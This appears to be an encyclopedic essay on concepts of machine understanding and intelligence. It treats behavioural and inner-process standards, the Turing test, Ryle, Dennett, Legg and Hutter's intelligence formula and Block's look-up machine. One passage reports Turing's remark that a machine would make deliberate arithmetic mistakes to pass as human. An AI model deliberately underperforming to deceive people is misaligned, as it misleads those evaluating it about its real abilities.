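# Deflationary and inflationary concepts of machine understanding and intelligence, and the risk of standards that humans would fail

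## Two kinds of concept of understanding and intelligence

Deciding whether a machine understands, or is intelligent, takes both facts about the machine and a concept of understanding or intelligence, and people who study the question disagree about the concept. Some hold that a system understands a subject if it can do what people who understand the subject do, such as answer questions about it or predict what will happen next. Others think a system could do all of that and understand nothing. They also require inner states that are about the subject, a history of contact with it, or conscious experience. A common reply, the parity argument, is that meeting a standard cannot be necessary for a capacity if humans who plainly have the capacity fail to meet it.

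Much of the disagreement about present systems is about which concept to use. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people who disagree about whether AI systems understand often differ less over the evidence than over what understanding requires. Intelligence also has many definitions, and one collection lists about seventy. After OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 in 2023, a group of researchers who had tested it at length wrote that one could reasonably view it as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern neural network research, ranked the AI systems of the period below a house cat. On Nguyen's reading, the researchers were thinking of breadth of performance, while LeCun was thinking of planning and reasoning. That difference explains much of the disagreement but not all of it, since whether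 a system can plan is partly a question of fact.

### LOOK-UP and EQUATION

One hypothetical example isolates the disagreement about concepts. It comes from *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026), a review by cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, and involves two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP is a table of finitely many observations, one for a fall of one second, one for two seconds and so on, and it returns the entry that matches the input. EQUATION computes the distance instead of storing observations. It uses the formula d = ½gt², from Newton's laws, where t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a two-second fall it returns 19.6 metres.

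On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION's formula ignores air friction, but the entries in LOOK-UP's table come from real falls, so they already include its effect.

Two scientists look at these results. Dr Benchmark concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding of falling objects, because Dr Benchmark thinks understanding consists, at least in part, in doing well on such tests. Dr Decode concludes that EQUATION has the deeper understanding, because Dr Decode thinks a test score is only a sign of understanding, which lies in the program's internal structure. EQUATION works from the relation between time and distance that produces the data, while LOOK-UP contains that relation at best implicitly. The scientists agree on the scores and on how both programs work, and running the same test again would not resolve their disagreement.

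Someone who judges only by behaviour can still prefer EQUATION to LOOK-UP, as Chen and colleagues point out. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION returns 30.6 metres, which is roughly right, while LOOK-UP has no entry. Anyone who counts answering new questions as part of what a program can do will prefer EQUATION without looking inside either program. The gap between 83% and 76% reflects a test that stayed close to the table's own entries.

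To see where the two ways of thinking differ, we have to compare programs that behave identically. Suppose the questions cover only falls of up to ten seconds, timed to the hundredth of a second, and someone fills LOOK-UP with all thousand entries, each calculated from the formula. The two programs now give the same answer to every such question. Anyone who thinks understanding consists in answering well must treat them alike, but Dr Decode can treat them differently, because one calculates its answers from a general relation and the other looks them up.

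A system satisfies a *deflationary concept* of a capacity if it behaves, or is disposed to behave, in the right ways. An *inflationary concept* also requires something behind the behaviour, such as conscious experience, a certain history, or mental content (what an inner state is about, which allows it to be true or false, or satisfied or not). Dispositions include the answers a system would give to questions that nobody has asked yet, so the 2.5-second fall counts against the original LOOK-UP even on a deflationary concept. Philosophers have long used bigger versions of the thousand-entry table, including John Searle's Chinese room and Ned Block's look-up machine, to argue that no deflationary concept can be right.

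### Abilities, inner models, causal history and subjective experience

Chen and colleagues sort the proposed requirements for a system to understand into four ingredients: abilities, inner models, causal history and subjective experience. Either of the first two can serve on its own as an account of understanding, while the last two are extra conditions added to one of those accounts. They do not rank the four by how demanding they are, but the ingredients can be roughly ordered by which differences between systems each one makes relevant.

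A concept of understanding that requires only abilities is deflationary, because only differences in behaviour are relevant to whether a system has an ability. Philosophers have proposed various abilities as the important ones, such as making predictions, solving problems, and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use leads to a view of this type, on which one understands "bottle" when one can use the word appropriately in different situations. It is difficult to infer what a system can do from what it has done. If EQUATION predicts well for falls in a vacuum, it may understand falling objects, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. More testing narrows the options, but attributing an ability always goes beyond the test results.

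Some concepts of understanding also require an inner model, meaning a representation whose structure matches the structure of the subject. Under these concepts, two systems that behave alike can differ in understanding. In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on sequences of legal Othello moves and found that they could recover the state of the board from its internal activity. In another, a system trained on taxi routes predicted routes well, but the street map implied by its predictions contained impossible streets. On a model-based view, those impossible streets count against the system's understanding of the city. The requirement for a model usually comes with some requirement about abilities, because few people would say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a brain scan revealed an inner model of the law.

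Causal history can distinguish systems that have the same internal states and behaviour. The review's example is an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, over many conversations. Another person, Alex B., is so similar that conversations with him or her would have left the therapist in exactly the same internal state. If it seems right to say that the therapist understands Alex but not Alex B., whom it has never met, then understanding depends on something that inspecting the system's current state could not reveal. A simpler example is an image classifier that assigns a picture to "class 949". On this view, the classifier is classifying the picture as a strawberry because people labelled pictures of strawberries and it learned from them.

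The last factor is subjective experience. When a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is, she means that the girl has not yet had certain experiences, not that she misunderstands the word. Understanding another person's grief may likewise take some experience of what grief is like. Philosophers disagree about whether two systems could match in behaviour, inner organisation and history and still differ in experience, and there is no accepted way of measuring experience that would settle the question. Chen and colleagues are inclined to think that experience matters mainly as a cause. Perhaps one can acquire a good inner model of love only by having felt it, in which case the understanding would lie in the model. They also mention that in humans the feeling of having understood something is a poor guide to whether one has.

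The order is rough, because a system can have a later ingredient and lack an earlier one. LOOK-UP in its original form has an excellent history because its entries come straight from real falls, friction included, while the description of EQUATION does not include the source of its formula. Someone who cared a great deal about history might credit LOOK-UP with some narrow understanding of how things fall on Earth and still deny that it understands gravity.

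Any concept that requires an inner model, a history or an experience is inflationary, so inflationary concepts can differ greatly in what they require. Someone who requires only a working inner model is much closer to the deflationary side than to someone who requires consciousness, and an argument against requiring consciousness may not count against requiring an inner model. The distinction between deflationary and inflationary concepts also applies to intelligence, with some borderline cases. Nguyen's list of the commonly accepted features of intelligence consists largely of abilities, such as learning, solving problems and planning, but it also includes efficiency under limited resources. EQUATION does with one line of arithmetic what the enlarged LOOK-UP does with a thousand stored numbers. If that makes EQUATION more intelligent, then intelligence depends partly on how a system produces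 its answers, and the concept is already mildly inflationary.

### Large language models

Most of the present dispute concerns *large language models* (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how developers make one. An LLM is a neural network, a very large set of simple units joined by connections with numerical weights. Developers train it to predict text rather than writing rules for it. They feed it text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. After "To be or not to", most of the probability should go to "be". A training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and repeats this over what are often trillions of words of text. After this stage, called pretraining, the network continues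 any text plausibly but follows instructions unreliably. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample conversations and on answers that people have ranked, so that users can talk to it and give it tasks.

This description leaves open whether an LLM is more like LOOK-UP or more like EQUATION. A network could in principle reduce its prediction errors by storing text or by working out the regularities that generate the text. LLMs do store some text, since they can reproduce certain passages from their training data word for word. But as Millière and Buckner point out, they also produce text that is not in that data, and their storage capacity is limited, so they are not literally look-up tables. How far they go beyond recombining familiar patterns depends on the finished network and cannot be inferred from the fact that its training consisted largely of predicting tokens.

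### What a capacity consists in, and how much evidence to ask for

Dr Benchmark and Dr Decode disagree about a *constitutive standard*, which specifies what a system must be or do to have the capacity. This differs from an *evidential standard*, which specifies how much evidence one needs before attributing the capacity. Someone who says "that isn't enough for understanding" about a high exam score could be applying either standard. They may think that understanding consists in something other than exam answers, or simply that the exam was too short.

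It is easy to assume that people with lenient concepts are also easily satisfied. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, are a clear counterexample. Their concept is thoroughly deflationary. Understanding a subject consists in answering questions about it well, and in their view an examination of the system's insides would add no useful information. They make this exact by treating a subject as a set of questions, with a probability for each question of coming up, and a scoring rule that gives every answer a mark between 0 and 1. An answer with a mark of 0 is "ridiculous". A system understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

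- its average mark over the whole set reaches a passing grade, for example 0.7;
- its chance of giving a ridiculous answer stays below a very small limit, r.

One way to choose r is to require a system that understands to have at least a 95% chance of answering 100 questions without giving a ridiculous answer. That requires (1 − r)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95, so r can be at most about 0.0005, or one question in 2,000. All of this belongs to the constitutive standard, so whether a system meets the two conditions doesn't depend on whether anyone tests it.

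The demands become severe when it comes to evidence. Nobody can ask every question, so Leyton-Brown and Shoham draw questions at random and calculate how much confidence the results justify. If a system answers n questions and none of the answers is ridiculous, one can be 95% confident that its true rate of ridiculous answers is no higher than 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 answers with none ridiculous, this upper limit is still 0.003, about six times too high. After 10,000 it is 0.0003, and the system passes. With three ridiculous answers among the 10,000, one could no longer be 95% confident that the system meets the standard. Their rule of thumb is that 1,000 questions are often enough to estimate the average mark, but 10,000 are needed to test for ridiculous answers. No school examination asks nearly that many questions, and with human graders at ten dollars an answer,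 testing one system in one subject would cost about $100,000.

The opposite combination is just as coherent and much more common in daily life. Someone may believe that getting a joke requires conscious amusement, and still conclude from a single laugh that a stranger got it.

The same distinction appears in seventy years of argument about the test of intelligence that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. On the behaviourist reading that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* traces to Searle, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if one thinks, so the test sets a constitutive standard. On the reading associated with the philosopher James Moor, a machine's success is evidence about whether it imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking brain. The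 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* draws finer distinctions. Passing might be necessary and sufficient for intelligence, or sufficient but not necessary. It might be a criterion, meaning a sufficient condition that other facts can override, or it might only make intelligence more probable.

Which objections matter depends on the reading one adopts. An intelligent alien might fail because it refuses to play games of pretence, but that is a problem only for the view that passing is necessary. Block's look-up machine is a problem for the view that passing is strictly sufficient. It is much less of a problem for the view that passing is good evidence, since nobody expects to meet such a machine.

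Even when all the evidence is behavioural, one has to distinguish what a system did on one occasion from what it can do. Cognitive scientists call these *performance* and *competence*. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the difference with one student who cheats on a test and gets a high mark without the ability it was meant to measure, and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. To avoid assuming that a machine has human-like knowledge, they define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A good score is therefore fallible evidence of competence, and a bad score is fallible evidence of its absence. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study LLMs recognise that a system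 can score well without competence but tend to forget that a competent system can score badly.

Machines can resemble the anxious student too. Millière and Rathkopf describe experiments with small networks that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. A network could already contain a general method for adding and still do badly on new sums, because answers it had memorised interfered with the method until further training removed them. For a while, the same network used something like LOOK-UP and something like EQUATION, and its scores were a poor measure of the second.

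Talk of an underlying competence need not involve an inflationary concept. The cheating student would fail without the crib sheet and the anxious student would pass in a calm room, and both of those are facts about how they are disposed to behave. Millière and Rathkopf give the same kind of reason for denying that a giant table of memorised sums is competent at addition, which is that the table could not produce the answer to a new sum.

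### Concepts and verdicts

The words "deflationary" and "inflationary" are also used in this literature to label verdicts about particular systems, a distinction independent of the one defined above. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) calls people inflationists if they hold that at least some attributions of mental states or capacities to LLMs are accurate or appropriate, and deflationists if they deny it. *The Cognitive Biases Behind Inflationary and Deflationary Claims about Large Language Models* (Palminteri and Pistilli, 2025) reserves "inflationary" for bolder claims, such as that LLMs are a significant step towards general intelligence or even machine consciousness, and uses "deflationary" for the dismissal of LLMs as mere tricksters. *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff) uses "deflationary"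 for the stance that dismisses LLMs as "just" next-token predictors.

Philosophers also use "deflationary" in an older sense, which applies to concepts. According to traditional theories, truth consists in something, such as correspondence to the facts or coherence among beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) explains that deflationists think all such proposals share a mistake. Deflationists still call sentences true as readily as anyone else, but they expect less of the concept.

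Similarly, the less a concept of belief requires, the more things will qualify as believers. Grzankowski and colleagues note that on a very permissive account, which they associate with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, even a chess computer might count as having beliefs. This deflationary concept leads to what they call an inflationist verdict. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's concept is as deflationary as any, but they concluded in 2024 that the LLMs of the time did not understand any nontrivial subject, because the models gave ridiculous answers too often. Newer models could reverse that verdict without any change in the concept.

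Grzankowski and colleagues defend a "modest inflationism", which allows attributing beliefs and desires to LLMs where those states can be understood in "metaphysically undemanding" terms. Their main example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, for whom a belief is an internal state that has a content and plays the right causal role. This definition requires far less than consciousness, but a system could not satisfy it by behaviour alone. The concept is therefore mildly inflationary, and they use it to support attributing beliefs to machines.

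Below, "deflationary" and "inflationary" describe only concepts. Someone who grants a given capacity to a given system is an *attributor*, and someone who denies it is a *sceptic*. An attributor who is wrong has made a *false attribution*, and a sceptic who is wrong has made a *missed attribution*. The same person can be an attributor about an LLM's beliefs and a sceptic about its consciousness.

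## The case for judging by behaviour

### The imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, declined to define thinking and replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. He reasoned that if "think" means whatever people ordinarily mean by it, an opinion poll could settle the question, which is absurd. In the original version of the game, a man and a woman exchange typed messages with an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which of them is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part, which people can find out by playing the game.

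Typing keeps physical capacities out of the test. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty competition, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The interrogator may ask about almost anything else. In Turing's sample questions, the interrogator asks for a sonnet, a chess move and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The player declines to write the sonnet, finds checkmate, and after about thirty seconds gives the sum as 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing does not comment on the error, but he says later that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, because accuracy would reveal that it was a machine.

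Turing's imitation game requires a machine to pass for a human, which is an odd requirement for a test of thinking. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow, and a machine might likewise do something that deserves to be called thinking and still not pass for a man. Turing considered this objection very strong, but he replied that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. On his view, therefore, a machine's failure would be little evidence that it cannot think.

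Turing's best argument for relying on conversation comes from oral examinations, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines an examiner questioning a machine that has written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A device that played back a recording of a sonnet could not answer such questions, because each one depends on the answer before it. Turing answered the complaint that such a machine might still feel nothing by saying that we cannot check other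 people's feelings either.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. Machines have since far exceeded that standard. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports a test from March 2025 in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Turing was wrong, however, to expect that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without being contradicted.

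### Ryle's regress

Turing avoided saying what thinking is. A year earlier the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle had given an account of intelligence on which it is a way of acting. Ryle (1949), in *The Concept of Mind*, was attacking what he called the dogma of the ghost in the machine, according to which intelligent behaviour is the outward effect of hidden mental events. One version of the dogma holds that to act intelligently is to do two things: think of the right rule, then follow it. The chef recites the recipe inwardly and then cooks. Ryle's main argument against this is a regress:

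1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if the agent has first considered a suitable rule, and has considered it intelligently.
2. Considering a rule is itself something that people do well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer might call to mind a cooking recipe, which would be a silly thing to consider.
3. So before he can consider the right rule intelligently, he must have considered, intelligently, which rule to consider.
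4. That earlier act needs another before it, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can get through an endless series of preliminaries, so nobody could ever act intelligently.
6. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

The same trouble comes up again when someone has found the right rule, because the rule is general and has to be applied to a particular situation. A soldier may accept every strategic principle in Clausewitz and still be a poor general if he cannot see what the principles require on this ground against this enemy. If seeing this took another rule, he would have to apply that one too. Ryle adds that people often act intelligently where nobody has formulated any rules. Witty people cannot say how they construct their jokes, and people avoided fallacies before Aristotle wrote down the rules of correct reasoning.

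The argument works against a fairly narrow target. The regress starts only because the inner step must itself be done intelligently. An inner process that simply runs, as EQUATION's arithmetic does, needs no earlier act of choosing a rule, so someone who thinks that understanding requires an inner model can accept all six steps of the argument. Psychologists who explain behaviour by inner mechanisms have still had to answer Ryle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Gilbert Ryle*, Fodor admitted that he was "in trouble" if it is a mistake to give mechanistic answers to questions Ryle regarded as conceptual. Fodor replied at length, and the philosopher Julia Tanney has argued that the replies fail.

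### Skill, luck and habit

If an intelligent act needs no separate inner act alongside it, it must differ from a lucky or mechanical one in some other way. Ryle locates the difference in what the performer can and would do on other occasions. One performance may not show it, because a clown trips just as a clumsy man does, and a parrot can squawk "Socrates is mortal" right after someone has stated the premises. A soldier who hits the bull's eye through skill will get close again when the wind strengthens or the target moves, and he can probably tell the man next to him how to allow for the wind. When a drunk makes the one chess move that wrecks his opponent's plan, the spectators put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules, he can't explain the move, and he would not have admired it in someone else's game.

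Crude behaviourism identifies a mental state with a particular piece of behaviour, or with a fixed response to a stimulus, so it would have to credit the drunk with a clever move. For Ryle, cleverness is a disposition, like the brittleness of glass. A glass that never breaks is still brittle if it would break when struck. But while brittleness shows itself in more or less one way, intelligence and traits of character show themselves in indefinitely many. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to describe actions, words, thoughts and feelings in a great many situations to convey her heroine's particular kind of pride.

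Reliability isn't enough either. A good clock keeps time and a trained seal does its tricks flawlessly, but neither notices its lapses or learns from them. Ryle contrasts habit, in which each performance repeats the last, with skill, in which earlier performances change later ones. Walking on a pavement is usually habit, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark tests each step and learns how to take the next.

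Ryle accepts that people think silently and claims only that silent thinking has no special status. A boy can do a sum in his head or out loud, and either way he is thinking carefully if he is checking his steps.

### Belief as predictability

Daniel Dennett developed a related idea about belief. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the *physical stance* means working out what the thing is made of and applying the laws of physics. Taking the *design stance* means assuming that it will do what its makers designed it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Taking the *intentional stance* means treating the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want,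 then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. A chess player can use this stance to predict that a computer won't take a knight if doing so would eventually lose it a rook.

Dennett holds that to have beliefs is simply to be a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously". He insists that whether someone believes there is milk in the fridge is an objective matter. The strategy picks up real patterns that other methods miss. Dennett compares an Earthling who predicts people's actions from their beliefs and desires with a Martian who tracks physical paths. In a passage reprinted in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he writes that the Earthling's success would look miraculous to anyone who lacked the strategy. If a friend has promised to come to dinner at eight, we expect her at eight whether she drives, walks or misses one bus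 and takes the next, even though these journeys have little in common physically.

On Dennett's account, what a belief leads to depends on everything else the agent believes and wants. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge won't go to get it if they dislike milk or think it has gone off. The account therefore differs from crude behaviourism, which would match the belief with some act, such as walking to the fridge.

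The account is very permissive. Dennett applies the strategy to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once told him always "wants" to find the best way to ground. Critics will say that a concept of belief that includes thermostats is flawed. The requirement that the strategy yield many predictions partly answers them. Attributing beliefs to a thermostat yields only one or two predictions, which anyone who knows what a thermostat is for could make anyway, while attributing beliefs to a person yields an endless supply. But this is a difference of degree, and the requirement doesn't specify how many predictions are enough.

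*Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives a more recent account. *Superficialism* about a property is the view that superficial facts alone determine whether something has it. For belief, Schwitzgebel takes these to be facts about actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience, together with transitional cognitive states that he ultimately explains in the same terms. On this view, the architecture of the mind or brain does not matter. Schwitzgebel departs from crude behaviourism by including potential behaviour, as Ryle did, and departs further by including experience. For example, someone who believes there is milk in the fridge would feel surprised to find none and might exclaim, and both the feeling and the exclamation are relevant to whether they have the belief.

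This concept of belief is inflationary because it includes experience, even though it ignores inner architecture. That makes it awkward to apply to machines if people can reasonably wonder whether some of them are conscious. For practical purposes, Schwitzgebel therefore offers a second, deflationary concept, belief*, which does not require conscious experience. He expects people to find it useful for some AI systems, and thinks we might forgive them for just calling it "belief".

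### A formula for intelligence

Ryle and Dennett give no way of ranking two systems, or of deciding how much skill at chess should count against skill at conversation. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to do both. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned it into a formula:

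Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π,μ)

The formula describes an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1. The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It gives the probability of each possible observation and reward, again given everything so far.
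- V(π,μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total can never exceed 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, called the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
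- Σ means adding up the weighted rewards over every such environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate.
- Υ(π), with the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think intelligence includes a preference for simple hypotheses. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but a test-taker who answered 58 would be marked wrong. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average.

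A toy version has two environments, both adapted from Legg and Hutter. In the switching game, the agent chooses "up" or "down" on each turn, and on turn k it earns 1/2ᵏ if it has changed its choice since the turn before. An agent that changes every time earns 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on, for a total of 1/2. In the slide game, the agent starts at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting there on turn k earns 1/2ᵏ⁺⁴. Climbing earns nothing, but on the next turn the agent slides down, and a slide on turn k earns 1/2ᵏ. An agent that always rests earns a total of 1/16, while one that climbs at every opportunity earns 1/3.

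Suppose the switching game has a complexity of 3 bits and the slide game 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. (Real programs would be longer.) Three agents play, and to keep the arithmetic simple, all of them know the rules from the start. SHORT-SIGHTED always takes the larger immediate reward. PLANNER looks two turns ahead. SPECIALIST plays the slide game perfectly but always makes the same choice in the switching game.

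| Agent | V in switching game | V in slide game | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHORT-SIGHTED | 1/2 | 1/16 | 0.064 |
| PLANNER | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.073 |
| SPECIALIST | 0 | 1/3 | 0.010 |

PLANNER's score, for example, is 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1/3. SPECIALIST comes last despite playing the more complex game perfectly. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter give a very low score to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level but could do nothing else.

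In the formula, V depends only on how probable each action is after each history, so two agents with the same probabilities get the same score, whatever produces them. Legg and Hutter accept this even for a gigantic look-up table, the standard counterexample to views of this kind. They also leave out computational efficiency, which Nguyen includes in his list of the features of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. V is also an expected reward rather than the result of a single game, so a lucky move like the drunk's would barely affect it.

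The weights are harder to defend. If a different reference machine gave the slide game 3 bits and the switching game 5, the slide game would be the simpler one. SPECIALIST would then score 0.042 and SHORT-SIGHTED 0.023, reversing their order. Legg and Hutter concede that the choice of machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent, though they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes relating intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity. So one can accept a behavioural concept of intelligence without accepting this way of weighting performance.

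Υ also can't be calculated exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. A practical test has to approximate it, for example by running the agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building such a test is not straightforward. Legg and Hutter don't regard this as an objection to the definition, because they separate what intelligence is from how well anyone can measure it. They did not know how humans would score. Much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses, and they thought some learning algorithms might do comparatively well.

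### The argument that LLMs have general intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that existing AI systems have general intelligence. They informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. Johnson reports that they look for both breadth, meaning ability in many domains, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. A pocket calculator, for example, has superhuman depth but no breadth. They do not require perfection or mastery of every field, since no human has either, and they do not require a system to work like a human mind.

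Their method is an inference to the best explanation, in which one accepts whatever hypothesis would best account for the evidence. When we judge other people's intelligence, they write in a passage quoted by Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, we do not look inside their heads. We go by behaviour, conversation and problem-solving. No single test is decisive, but the evidence builds up. As Johnson describes it, they sort this evidence into three tiers:

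- *conversation*: basic literacy and the ability to hold an adequate conversation, roughly what Turing's test measures;
- *expert work*: gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning;
- *revolutionary discovery*: scientific breakthroughs of a kind that few humans ever make.

They concluded that the leading LLMs had reached the first two tiers. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence "on the basis of much weaker evidence". This is hard to dispute as a description of what we do. We usually do so after a few minutes' talk with a stranger, without requiring anything like an olympiad medal, which most people have never won. But the comparison supports the conclusion about LLMs only if the same behaviour is equally good evidence of intelligence in LLMs and in people, which the philosopher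 Tim Maudlin denies in a comment at Daily Nous.

Someone who thinks that intelligence is an inner process could still infer it from behaviour, so an inference to the best explanation does not require a deflationary concept. But Chen, Belkin and colleagues' concept does seem deflationary, judging by their answer to one objection. When critics say that LLMs lack a model of the world, Chen, Belkin and colleagues reply that a system has one if it can say correctly how things would turn out under other conditions. Dr Decode would treat good predictions only as a sign of an inner model.

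People who judge intelligence by behaviour can still disagree about which behaviour matters. One objection to calling LLMs intelligent is that they need far more text to learn a language than a child hears. Chen, Belkin and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain level plays as well as one who took a single year. Legg and Hutter count speed of learning as part of intelligence, and on their measure an agent that learns sooner will generally collect more reward. An LLM's long training would not lower its score if measurement began afterwards, but slowness to learn in new environments would. *Turing cycles*, a short reply to the *Nature* article, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of related abilities. If so, the answer to the article's question may depend on which abilities are meant.

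The argument does not depend on the third tier, because almost no human reaches it and we don't hold that against them. Discoveries matter more as a reply to critics who, as Johnson reports, think LLMs only rearrange their training data and will fail on any really new problem. If an AI system proves a theorem nobody had proved before, it cannot have copied the proof.

Such a proof is weaker evidence of breadth. General intelligence is supposed to cover many domains, and mathematics is a single field in which answers are unusually easy to check. When mathematicians guide the work, they also deserve some of the credit.

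### Public tests, one rule and predictions

Ryle thought that his opponents could not explain how people judge each other's intelligence. Teachers, examiners and novelists do this all the time, and they can usually discover and correct their mistakes. If intelligence were a hidden cause that nobody else could observe, they could never check their judgements, and it is unclear how anyone would have learned to use words like "stupid" and "witty". They can check them if intelligence is a matter of what people do and would do, because the evidence is then public. Similarly, someone who doubts Leyton-Brown and Shoham's result for a particular system can draw another thousand questions and ask them.

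A behavioural concept also allows one rule for every kind of system. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that could apply to humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, without assuming that intelligence requires neurons. Particular tests can still be unfair. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through their other senses, so an experimenter who tested them only with pictures would underrate them. The experimenter could correct this by using a better test while keeping the same concept of intelligence.

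Anyone who says that the soldier is a good shot, and wasn't just lucky, is also predicting how his next ten shots will go. Similarly, a high value of Υ implies that an agent will cope with most simple environments and many complex ones. Legg and Hutter use this to challenge people who think understanding is something beyond performance. If understanding affects an agent's performance in any well-defined situation, then Υ already measures it in part, because the sum includes that situation. If it never affects performance, they say, it isn't clear how one would define it.

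## The case for requiring something inside

Defenders of inflationary concepts have several answers to Legg and Hutter's challenge. The least demanding requires a system to produce its behaviour in a suitable way.

### Processing: Block's look-up machine

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, tries to refute the view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone, but first he strengthens it. Turing's test relies on human judges, who are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and generously supposes that someone has defined which replies are "sensible".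 The improved definition is that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason at all, is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He writes "capacity" because a person who is paralysed, or who chooses to act stupid, is still intelligent.

This definition survives an objection that defeats behavioural definitions of pain. A perfect actor could show every sign of pain without feeling any, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Block's machine is meant to show how:

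1. Consider every conversation that two parties could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because there are finitely many strings of letters that anyone could type in that time.
2. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which the second party's replies are all sensible. To give the replies a consistent personality, they might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would answer.
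3. They record these conversations on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth, and so on.
4. The machine can reply sensibly to whatever the interrogator types, so the definition counts it as intelligent.
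5. But it has, in Block's words, "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun.
6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces its replies.

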